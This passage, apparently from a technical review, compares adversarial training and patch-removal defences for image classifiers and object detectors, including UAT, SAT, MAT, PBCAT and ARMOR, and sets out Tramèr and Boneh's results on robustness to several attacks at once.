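This roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. A faster version takes both gradients from the same backward pass and adds almost no computation. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, UAT reached 91.8% accuracy under a universal attack and 93.5% on clean images, compared with 86.1% and 87.25% for image-specific PGD training, so the easier goal preserved more clean accuracy here. The faster version of UAT reached 86.1% under attack. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) later gained another 3 points by keeping one perturbation per class.

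UAT relies on the perturbation adapting quickly enough as the model's weights change, and Mummadi and colleagues doubted that one step per batch was enough. Because UAT also trains against only one perturbation at a time, the model can learn to resist patterns similar to the current one while remaining vulnerable to very different ones. The patch results below show this failure.

### Optimising one patch per batch

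Shared adversarial training (SAT) computes its perturbations from scratch for every batch. Mummadi and colleagues split the batch into groups of s images and run PGD on one shared perturbation per group, using the group's average gradient. With s = 1, this is ordinary image-specific training. As s doubles, the highest possible average loss falls or stays the same, but never drops below the universal loss. Larger groups therefore approximate the universal attacker more closely, with about the same amount of computation as image-specific training.

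On CIFAR-10, a universal ℓ∞ perturbation of size 14.9 raised the undefended model's error rate to 75%. A model trained using SAT with groups of 64 reached that error rate only at size 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or at 44.1 when clean accuracy was allowed to fall from 93.25% to 90%. An epoch of SAT took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two defences that use stored perturbations. SAT was also more robust than both at a given clean accuracy.

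With a fresh perturbation for every group, the model can't memorise a fixed set. But each perturbation is fitted to its own small group and may not work on other images. The search for each one is also short, at four steps in these experiments. A model can learn to withstand perturbations found in a few steps from random noise and still fail against those found by a longer search. The short search matters more for patches, whose pixels can take any value, than for perturbations that must stay within a small limit.

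### Meta adversarial training step by step

Meta adversarial training (MAT) combines a large store of patches with continual updates. It uses the meta-learning algorithm Reptile to look for starting patches from which a few gradient steps reach a good solution. Metzen and colleagues tested MAT on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, with patches of 24×24 pixels (14% of the image).

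Before training, they create 1,000 stored patches. Each gets a fixed target class, with five patches per class, and starts as a shrunken training image of that class. Each also gets a fixed step size α between 0.0001 and 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The different targets and step sizes discourage the patches from all converging on the same weakness. Training then repeats these steps for every image:

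1. Draw five stored patches at random, paste each at a random position and keep the one with the highest loss. (The published pseudocode actually draws six.)
2. Starting from that patch, Ξ, take five gradient-sign steps towards its target class. Call the result ξ.
3. Update the model on the image with ξ pasted in, using the true label.
4. Replace the stored patch by Ξ ← (1 − σ)Ξ + σξ, with σ = 0.25.

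If several images in a batch use the same stored patch, the last step uses the average of their results.

Take a stored patch with only four pixel values, Ξ = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60), and α = 0.04. Suppose that the attack raises the first and third values at every step, lowers the second at every step, and alternately raises and lowers the fourth. After five steps and clipping to the range from 0 to 1, ξ = (0.70, 0.00, 1.00, 0.64). The model trains on this patch. The stored patch moves only a quarter of the way towards it:

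0.75 × (0.50, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60) + 0.25 × (0.70, 0.00, 1.00, 0.64) = (0.55, 0.15, 0.925, 0.61)

The small move matters because ξ fits one image at one position. If the next image pulls the first value down by 0.20, to 0.35, the stored value returns to 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50. Changes that help on only one image tend to cancel, while changes that help on many images accumulate. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so over 75 epochs each stored patch is the starting point about 7,500 times on average. The model therefore trains on patches that have had thousands of steps of optimisation, although training runs only five steps per image.

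With one stored patch, one gradient step and σ = 1, the method reduces to UAT.

### Results on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues optimised new universal patches against each trained model, without using MAT's stored patches. Some attacks started from random noise and some from image crops. Others allowed only smooth, low-frequency patterns. A "transfer" attack started from patches that had worked at earlier stages of the same model's training. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

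| Training | Clean | Random start | Crop start | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Image-specific patches | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| SAT | 58 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| UAT | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| MAT | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |
| MAT, stored patches start as noise | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
| MAT, no target classes | 58 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
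| MAT, one random draw instead of five | 58 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| MAT, one gradient step | 58 | 55 | 53 | 53 | 46 | 45 |
| MAT, σ = 1 | 58 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

UAT seemed fairly robust, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 9% when the attack started from image crops. Its training patch had started as noise, and the model had apparently learned to resist only patches optimized from noise. SAT and image-specific training could also seem more robust than they were. From a random start, very few of the attack settings that Metzen and colleagues tried greatly reduced these models' accuracy, so a tester who chose the step size badly could have missed the weakness.

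In the ablations, the crops matter most. Removing them lowers MAT's worst-case accuracy by 30 points, while each of the other changes lowers it by 3 to 8 points. This makes the main comparison with UAT somewhat unfair, since UAT did not use crops. When both methods start from noise, MAT's accuracy is 23% and UAT's is 9%. Someone short of computing time could try starting UAT from a crop, which Metzen and colleagues did not test.

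MAT's advantage also held against attacks that started from noise and against low-frequency patches, so it doesn't depend only on training from the same kind of starting point as the test attack. Under the random search of Croce and colleagues, which uses no gradients, MAT scored 57% and the other defences between 23% and 27%, so it is unlikely that MAT merely made the gradients useless to the attacker. MAT also outperformed the other methods at every patch size below 40×40. Against universal ℓ∞ perturbations of size 20/255, a version of MAT kept 39% accuracy, compared with 21% for image-specific training and 17% for UAT, but clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48%.

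All of these patch attacks were universal, so the 53% doesn't show how MAT would do against image-specific patches.

### How weak was the image-specific baseline?

The 6% for image-specific training seems to contradict the result from Rao and colleagues, whose patch-trained CIFAR-10 model withstood a universal patch well. The tests differ in dataset, patch size and attack strength, and the training attacks differ too. For their baseline, Metzen and colleagues started each patch from random noise at a random position and took only five steps. They drew the step size at random on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.1, as in MAT.

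Half of the steps drawn this way are smaller than about 0.0032. Half of the training patches therefore remained practically noise, since none of their pixel values could change by more than 0.016, or 4 on the 0–255 scale. Fewer than a quarter of the patches could change by as much as 0.1 at any pixel value, whereas DOA's settings let every value reach black or white. Small steps can work for MAT because the changes accumulate in the stored patches, but the baseline discards its patches after every batch.

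The 6% is therefore about what training on nearly random patches should give, and it is not evidence that well-optimised image-specific patches fail to protect against universal ones. SAT used a fixed step of 0.2, large enough to reach any pixel value in five steps, and did no better. This suggests that five steps from noise are too few even at a sensible step size. Metzen and colleagues did not tune these step sizes extensively, and they did not compare MAT with DOA or with Rao and colleagues' training. It is still not known which approach protects best against universal patches.

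### Traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 detector on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The patches measured 64×64 pixels, covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. With only four classes, MAT used ten stored patches, a single draw and three gradient steps. Without an attack, every model had an average precision of 41%. The table shows average precision under the strongest attack.

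| Training | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 9% |
| UAT | 26% |
| MAT, stored patches start as noise | 35% |
| MAT, stored patches start as image crops | 38% |
| MAT from noise, one gradient step | 27% |
| MAT from noise, one gradient step, one stored patch | 17% |

Under attack, every defended model found 42% to 45% of the real lights (its recall), compared with 37% for the undefended model. UAT protected well against patches that hide lights, but patches could still make the detector report lights that weren't there. UAT again looked much better against random starts (40% average precision) than against low-frequency patches (26%).

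### Five rounds of patches and detectors on YOLOv10

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. They optimised patches to hide people from a YOLOv10 detector, trained the detector on those patches for 100 epochs, optimised new patches against the trained detector, and continued for five rounds. They ran the experiment with one or three new patches per round, and either kept the old patches in training or discarded them. For testing, they optimised four more patches against each detector and did not train on them.

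Average precision on clean images stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 for the detectors trained on one patch per round. Plain grey patches lowered it to between 0.52 and 0.54, so Bayer and colleagues measured each attack by how far it fell below the score with grey patches. When training used one patch per round and no old ones, attacks lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Every trained detector did better than the original against first-round patches, but patches from later rounds were on average much more damaging.

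Three patches per round helped, but when the old ones were gone the detectors partly lost their earlier protection. The second-round detector, for instance, did worse against first-round patches than the first-round detector had. Keeping the old patches fixed this, and keeping them with three new ones per round gave the best results overall. These gains probably don't come from weaker test patches. On 21 undefended YOLO detectors, several of the later patches from this setting lowered average precision more than those from the one-patch version. (Bayer and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker patches, but lower precision under attack means a stronger patch.)

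They conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, because even the later detectors only partly recovered the precision they had with grey patches, and new patches kept exposing weaknesses. This conclusion applies to the training they tested, a form of the stored-set shortcut. Each detector was trained on at most 15 different patches, which stayed fixed for all 100 epochs. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, which ruled out a much larger set.

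A mismatch in patch size may also cause part of the remaining weakness. The training patches measured 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's box, while those in the main test measured 50%. Bayer and colleagues caution that they did not study the effect of such differences, and they tested only one class of object.

Their result is therefore weak evidence about methods that regenerate patches continually. The experiment did not include MAT, which changes its patches with every batch, or PBCAT, a detector training method that computes new ones for each batch. The five slow rounds show that a detector can overfit to a handful of fixed patches, even when each round's patches are new, but they do not show that training must fail when the patches are updated as the weights change.

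## Training object detectors

Adversarial training can also protect object detectors, but training on patches alone did not protect the detector in the most thorough published test. PBCAT, a 2025 method that trains on images with patches on the objects and faint noise over the whole image, gave the best results in that test. It raised the detector's AP50 for people from 37.3 to 77.6 under a patch attack, and from almost zero to 60.2 and 56.4 under two adversarial clothing patterns. Training on ℓ∞ noise alone also helped that detector, but it made another detector more vulnerable to patches.

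### What changes from classifiers

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a detector outputs a list of any length of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It scores many candidate boxes, drops those with low confidence, and keeps only the most confident box in any group that overlaps heavily. To hide a person, an attacker only has to push the confidence score of every candidate box around that person below the threshold.

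AP50 counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A 100×100 box that sits 33 pixels to one side of a true box of the same size is correct because the overlap is 6,700/13,300, or 50.4%, but at 34 pixels the overlap drops to 49.3% and the box is incorrect. Like any average precision, AP50 covers all confidence thresholds.

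The training loss also has two parts, one for the classes and one for the box coordinates:

L_d = L_class + L_box

An attack can raise either of a detector's two losses. Zhang and Wang (2019) extended adversarial training to detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* and studied how the two losses interact. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) applied their method to SSD, a one-stage detector, using ℓ2 perturbations. They tested it on Pascal VOC photographs with 20 kinds of object. At the test limit of 5, a typical pixel value changes by about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows AP50 averaged over the classes.

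| SSD detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Erasing objects | Inventing objects | Changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |

The detector was trained only against attacks on the class and box losses, but the training helped about as much against the three attacks on the right. The detector remained more vulnerable to attacks on the class loss, and clean AP50 fell by almost 15 points. With batch normalisation (layers that rescale the network's internal values), the trained detector did much worse, scoring 46.6 on clean images. Lébé and colleagues did not test patches.

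Patches complicate training further because an image may contain a dozen objects, each with its own patch, and the position searches designed for classifiers would have to run for every patch.

The other complication is that a patch's position and size can reveal the object's bounding box. Suppose every training patch is centred in its box and has a side 0.28 times the box's diagonal. From a 40-pixel patch alone, the detector could infer the box's centre and its diagonal of about 140 pixels. It would then do well in training but learn little about finding objects.

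### How PBCAT builds a training image

In *PBCAT*, Xiao Li, Yiming Zhu and colleagues place each patch at random within its box. They use the gradient to decide which parts of the patch to keep, so they need no trial positions. Training repeats these steps on a batch of images:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the images with their current perturbation. This gives the gradient with respect to both the weights and the pixels. Update the weights.
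2. Move the patch content δₚ by 8/255 in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign, and clip it to ±64/255. Update the global noise δg in the same way, with a step and a limit of 4/255.
3. Give each labelled object a patch with a probability of 50%. Draw the patch's centre from a Gaussian distribution around the centre of the box.
4. Cut each square patch into 8×8 = 64 sub-patches, average the size of the gradient in each, and keep the 32 with the highest averages.
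5. Combine the patches and the noise, and return to step 1. After eight rounds, move on to the next batch.

The combined perturbation is

δ = Apply(δₚ ⊙ M, x) + δg, with ‖δg‖∞ ≤ 4/255

where M is 1 in the sub-patches that stay and 0 in the others, and Apply puts each masked patch in its place on the image x. On the 0–255 scale, take a pixel value of 100 with δₚ = 50 and δg = −4. In a sub-patch that stays, it becomes 146. In a discarded sub-patch, or anywhere outside the patch, it becomes 96.

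The patch's side is √2/5, or about 0.28, of the box's diagonal. For a box twice as tall as it is wide, the full patch has 20% of the box's area, and the half that is kept has 10%. Because the patch's centre is random, the detector can't use it to locate the box, but it can still infer the diagonal from the patch's size. Leaving half of the objects without a patch limits how much the detector can rely on patch size.

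These training patches are weaker than real ones. They change each pixel value by at most 64, a quarter of the full range, so the object remains partly visible underneath, whereas a printed patch covers it completely. However, the small limit should make the gradient ranking more reliable than ROA's, which uses the gradient to predict the effect of an opaque rectangle.

The detector's backbone, the network that turns the image into features, is a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Xiao Li and colleagues consider such a backbone necessary for adversarial training of detectors. They left out the YOLO family because no robust weights were available for its custom backbones. They trained the whole detector for 48 epochs on MS-COCO, which has 118,287 training images and 80 kinds of object.

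### Results against a patch and two clothing patterns

The main tests use Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them and refines their boxes. All three attacks try to hide people:

- AdvPatch pastes one universal patch onto every person, with penalties that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.
- AdvTexture covers the clothing with a repeating pattern, so that it works from many viewing angles.
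- AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

The attacks were digital and adaptive, meaning that each was designed to account for the defence it was tested against. The patch tests used photographs from the Inria Person dataset, and the clothing tests used a 3D figure rendered into 130 background scenes. The table gives AP50 for detecting people.

| Defence | Inria: clean | AdvPatch | Rendered: clean | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
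|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS (smooths areas with sharp pixel changes) | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC (finds patches with a trained network and removes them) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi (finds areas of high entropy and fills them in) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ training, Zhang and Wang's method | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
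| ℓ∞ training, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT leads by 13 points against the patch and by more against the clothing, and its clean AP50 on Inria is less than a point below the undefended detector's. Jedi and SAC both did better than ℓ∞ training against the patch. The paper describes SAC as the best defence without adversarial training, but Jedi is well ahead of it in the paper's own table. A pattern that covers most of a person is hard to remove without also removing the person, and none of the ten defences without adversarial training exceeded 6.0 against the clothing.

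The two ℓ∞ rows suggest that a robust backbone matters most against AdvTexture, where AP50 rose from 1.4 to 30.5. The rows also differ in training method, so the backbone may not account for the whole gain.

One clothing pattern has to repeat and the other has to resemble camouflage, so neither is the strongest possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised a clothing texture pixel by pixel in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which lowered the score of an ℓ∞-trained Faster R-CNN to 5.97. They did not test PBCAT.

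*PBCAT* also tests detectors on all 80 MS-COCO object classes, with a PGD patch on every object. Average AP50 was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 with ℓ∞ training and 37.8 with PBCAT. In videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, the PBCAT-trained detector found the wearer in most frames, but the paper gives no exact rate. It also reports no results under an ℓ∞ attack, so PBCAT's robustness to norm-bounded perturbations is unknown, even though the method trains on them.

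### Which parts of PBCAT matter

The ablation changes one component at a time. The third row comes from a separate test in which the sub-patches to keep were chosen at random.

| Training perturbation | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and global noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches and global noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
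| Half with the largest gradients and global noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The full method scores 63.3 against AdvTexture in the ablation tables but 60.2 in the main table and two others. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It is too small to affect any comparison here, but it is a reason to give little weight to gaps of two or three points.

Training on patches alone left the detector at 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3. This is surprising because patch training gave classifiers large gains. The training patches may have been too weak, since they can change a pixel value by only a quarter of its range. Patch training can work on detectors: Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light detector kept nearly all of its average precision with no added noise, though their patches never touched the lights. The 35.4 is therefore evidence only about this training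 recipe.

Adding noise more than doubled the score under the patch attack. The table has no row for noise alone, but the ℓ∞-trained detector with the robust backbone is a close substitute, because PBCAT largely follows its training recipe. That detector scored 56.1 under the patch attack and 30.5 and 39.6 under the two clothing patterns. The detector trained on square patches plus noise scored 17 points higher under the patch attack but 6 and 20 points lower under the clothing patterns, so it seems to have partly specialised in square patches.

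Gradient selection removed that disadvantage, and a comparison with random selection helps explain why. Against AdvCaT, keeping a random half of the sub-patches raised AP50 from 19.5 to 47.0, so most of the gain came from breaking up the square. Against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, a random half did worse than the whole square, and only selection by gradient improved on it.

### Why larger training patches hurt

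Clothing covers far more of a person than a patch does, so training with larger patches might help. Xiao Li and colleagues tried three sizes, this time with 16 sub-patches. The second column gives the full patch's area as a share of a box twice as tall as it is wide, and half of that area remains after the selection.

| Patch side as a share of the diagonal | Share of the box | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
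|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 20% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 45% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 80% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The middle size helped slightly against patches, but the largest lowered the score against them by 15 points and halved the score against AdvTexture. Xiao Li and colleagues report that training with large, strong perturbations converged slowly. They guess that such patches destroy too much of the object and that the network lacks the capacity to handle them. If little of a person remains visible, the detector is trained to predict a box that the image no longer supports.

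Loss of information probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a change of at most 64 leaves much of the object recognisable. The attack may become too strong for the detector to make progress, as happened to classifiers under ℓ∞ training at ε = 16. The faint global noise is a sensible compromise under either explanation, because it exposes the detector to an attack on every part of the object while hiding almost nothing.

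PBCAT is sensitive to its other settings too. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered AP50 from 60.2 to 19.0 against AdvTexture, and from 77.6 to 63.0 against AdvPatch. Keeping 30% gave 43.7 and 51.3. Selecting single pixels instead of 64 blocks gave the best result against AdvCaT, 59.4, but only 20.4 against AdvTexture. The paper compares these settings on the same attacks it uses for its main results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Anyone who uses the method on other data will probably need to tune it again, preferably on attacks they leave out of the final test.

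### ℓ∞ training does not help every detector

*PBCAT* repeats the tests on FCOS, a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. It trains both with weaker patches, with a limit of 32/255. The table shows AP50.

| Detector and training | PGD patches on MS-COCO | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, undefended | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, ℓ∞ training | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
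| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, undefended | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, ℓ∞ training | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Under AdvPatch, ℓ∞ training lowered FCOS's AP50 from 53.9 to 29.9 but raised DN-DETR's from 2.4 to 23.5. Against adversarial clothing, it clearly helped FCOS but not DN-DETR. Its effect was just as unpredictable for classifiers, helping on road signs and hurting on faces. The paper doesn't report clean AP50 for these two detectors, so a general loss of accuracy could explain part of FCOS's drop under AdvPatch. It can't be the main cause, because the same FCOS detector scored 30 points higher than the undefended one against AdvTexture.

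PBCAT was best in every column for both detectors, but sometimes only by a small margin. It beat the undefended FCOS by only 4 points under AdvPatch, and ℓ∞ training by about 1 point under PGD patches. A defender should therefore test the exact detector they plan to use and compare it with an undefended version as well as with other defences.

### Removing patches instead of training against them

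Patch-removal defences score much higher when the attack isn't designed to evade them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine of these defences on 11 detectors, using patches optimised against the undefended detectors. The average AP50 for people was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with NutNet, the best defence. NAPGuard, which uses a second detector to find patches, raised Faster R-CNN from 46.4 to 85.8, but reached only 47.0 in PBCAT's adaptive test. The two tests used different patches, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacker's knowledge of the defence. Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. PAD resisted them better, but it needs about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

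Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show a weakness of adversarial training through a direct comparison in *AdROD*. They trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches and then attacked several kinds of object. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, so lower is better.

| Object and patch | Undefended | LGS | SAC | Jedi | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
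| Stop sign, standard | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Stop sign, smooth | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 9.3 |
| Person, rectangle | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 67.6 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 64.6 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Car, freely placed | 86.8 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 50.4 |

Adversarial training was by far the best of these defences on stop signs. It gave some protection to traffic lights and cars but none to people, and square patches on people succeeded more often than they did against the undefended detector. SAC, by contrast, removed most square patches on people but had no effect on stop signs. The training set should therefore include patches on every class an attacker might want to hide, as PBCAT's does.

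These patches were optimised against the undefended detector, so adaptive patches would probably succeed more often against all of the defences. *AdROD* instead proposes a system that generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame and combines their outputs. The system was not trained on patches, and attack success rates against it were between 8.8% and 28.8%.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) split the image into coarse and fine patterns, blur any area where these are unusually strong, and pass the result to an ℓ∞-trained detector. An attacker has to use fainter patterns to avoid the blurring, and these are closer to the perturbations used in ℓ∞ training. They report an AP50 under adaptive attacks more than 21 points higher than that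 of earlier defences.

### Training with a few hundred images

All of this assumes plenty of labelled images, which a detector for one particular camera may not have. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had only 780 training images from a fixed camera above a street, and wanted to find cars with an adversarial patch on the roof. They tried adversarial fine-tuning, but found it highly unstable and left its results out. Their own method uses patches of random pixels, so it isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. It fine-tunes YOLOv3 in three phases:

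1. Train on ordinary images.
2. Paint everything outside the cars' boxes black, put a random patch on every car, and continue training.
3. Mix the original images back in, so that the detector doesn't learn to report anything that isn't black.

The measure was the detector's average confidence in the real cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting a car. Under a patch optimised against the defence, confidence was 0.14 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.62 with ARMOR. Training with random patches alone gave only 0.25, so most of the gain came from blacking out the background. Other versions of the attack lowered confidence with ARMOR to 0.48. When a patch made without knowledge of the defence was printed and placed on a real car, confidence was 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR.

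The same experiment shows a weakness of average precision. Under the defence-aware patch, the ordinarily fine-tuned detector still had an average precision of 0.95, although its average confidence in the cars was only 0.14. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on the scores themselves. If an attack lowers the confidence of every car but the cars still rank above the background, average precision barely changes, while a system with a threshold of 0.5 misses most of the cars. Papers that report AP50, including PBCAT, should therefore also report the share of objects the detector still finds at the threshold it will use in practice.

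## Training for patches and norm-bounded perturbations together

In most tests, training a model on several kinds of attack at once makes it more robust to the whole set than training on any one of them, but less robust to each attack than training on that attack alone. Nearly all of the evidence comes from combinations of norm-bounded attacks. Wu and colleagues found that neither training on patches nor training on ℓ∞ noise can replace the other, but very few published experiments train one classifier on both and measure its robustness to both.

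### Three ways to combine attacks

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two training objectives that run every attack on every image. The average objective averages the losses from all the attacks, while the max objective uses only the highest loss for each image. Running one randomly chosen attack per batch takes less compute.

The following invented example uses two classes, two attacks and a batch of three images. With two classes, the model classifies an image correctly whenever its loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

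| Image | Loss under ℓ∞ noise | Loss under a patch | Average | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 (patch) |
| B | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 (ℓ∞) |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 (patch) |
| Batch | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 1.63 |

The average objective gives each of the six attacked images a weight of one sixth. The max objective gives the patched versions of A and C and the noisy version of B a weight of one third each, and gives the other three images zero weight. With random sampling, the batch loss is either 0.70 or 1.23. Its expected value is 0.97, the same as for the average objective, but individual updates vary more.

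If patches produced the higher loss on every image, the max objective would train on patches alone until the model had improved enough against them for ℓ∞ noise to produce the higher loss on some images. Anyone who uses this objective should therefore record how often each attack produces the higher loss.

The model classifies A and C correctly under ℓ∞ noise and B and C correctly under patches, so its accuracy is 67% against each attack alone. Its union accuracy is 33%, because C is the only image it classifies correctly under both. Union accuracy is the better measure when an attacker can choose the attack for each image, and the max objective is meant to improve it.

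### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Their data have two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d each come from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

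If d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, then η is only 0.02, so each weak feature alone gives almost no information about the label. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The sign of x₀ matches the label 95% of the time, so a classifier could use either the sum or x₀.

Each attack destroys one of these sources. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 2η, here 0.04, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.02y to −0.02y, which makes their sum point to the wrong label, but it can't change the sign of x₀. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip x₀ between 1 and −1, but applied to the weak features instead, it would move their sum by only 2.

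Tramèr and Boneh prove the conflict by comparing two attacked examples:

1. After the ℓ∞ attack, an example with label +1 has an x₀ that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1.
2. After the ℓ1 attack, an example with label −1 also has an x₀ that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1.
3. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often in both. If it does so with probability a, it is right with probability a on the +1 example and 1 − a on the −1 example.
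4. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%.

The average accuracy is thus 50%, no better than ignoring the input. Stronger attacks within the same limits could only lower it.

The result extends to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. A second theorem, on slightly different data, covers ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or translations. If a translation can move x₀ to any of 49 positions, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

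Neither theorem is about patches, but the ℓ1 attack in the proof changes only x₀. A patch that covers x₀ could do the same, so the argument would carry over to patches on these data. The argument doesn't show that real images have the same problem, because the conflict depends on all the strong evidence being in one place. Suppose instead that the strong feature appears three times, far enough apart that a patch can cover only one copy, and that every copy always equals y. A majority vote of the copies then resists both attacks, since faint noise can't change their signs and a patch can change only one copy.

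Photographs of objects may be somewhere in between. A stop sign's shape, colour and word spread over much of the image, while the digit that distinguishes two speed-limit signs may fit under one sticker. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether patch robustness and ℓ∞ robustness conflict in practice.

### The conflict on real images

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained models with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255 (about 7.8) or both. They tested the models on 1,000 images with several attacks, including some that use no gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent.

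| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average objective | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max objective | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If training for one threat did not conflict with training for the other, one model could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The max objective fell 5 points short of that but beat the best specialist by 8 points. The results of the two joint objectives differ by only 17 images, too few to favor either one.

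Both jointly trained models reached 100% accuracy on the training data. They could fit both attacks but did less well on new images, perhaps because they memorised examples instead of learning features that resist both. More training data might therefore narrow the gap.

Results were worse on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together. The best joint model had a union accuracy of 52.4%, compared with a possible 71.8%. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients aren't useful for finding adversarial examples. The networks had learned filters that respond only when a pixel value rises above a threshold just beyond the reach of the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the filter's gradient is zero until it does. PGD therefore can't use the gradient to find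 which pixel to change, but attacks that don't rely on gradients succeeded.

The same could happen in joint training with patches, since a patch can also change pixel values by far more than the ℓ∞ limit. The fault would then affect training as well as testing, because PGD would keep producing weak patches.

Union accuracy also doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who mixes attacks on one image. Tramèr and Boneh gave such an attacker a share β of one attack's budget and 1 − β of the other's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% to 58.0% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and from 65.7% to 56.0% for ℓ∞ and rotations or translations. An attacker who edits an image file could use the full budget of both a patch and ℓ∞ noise, which is a stronger attack than either of these mixtures.

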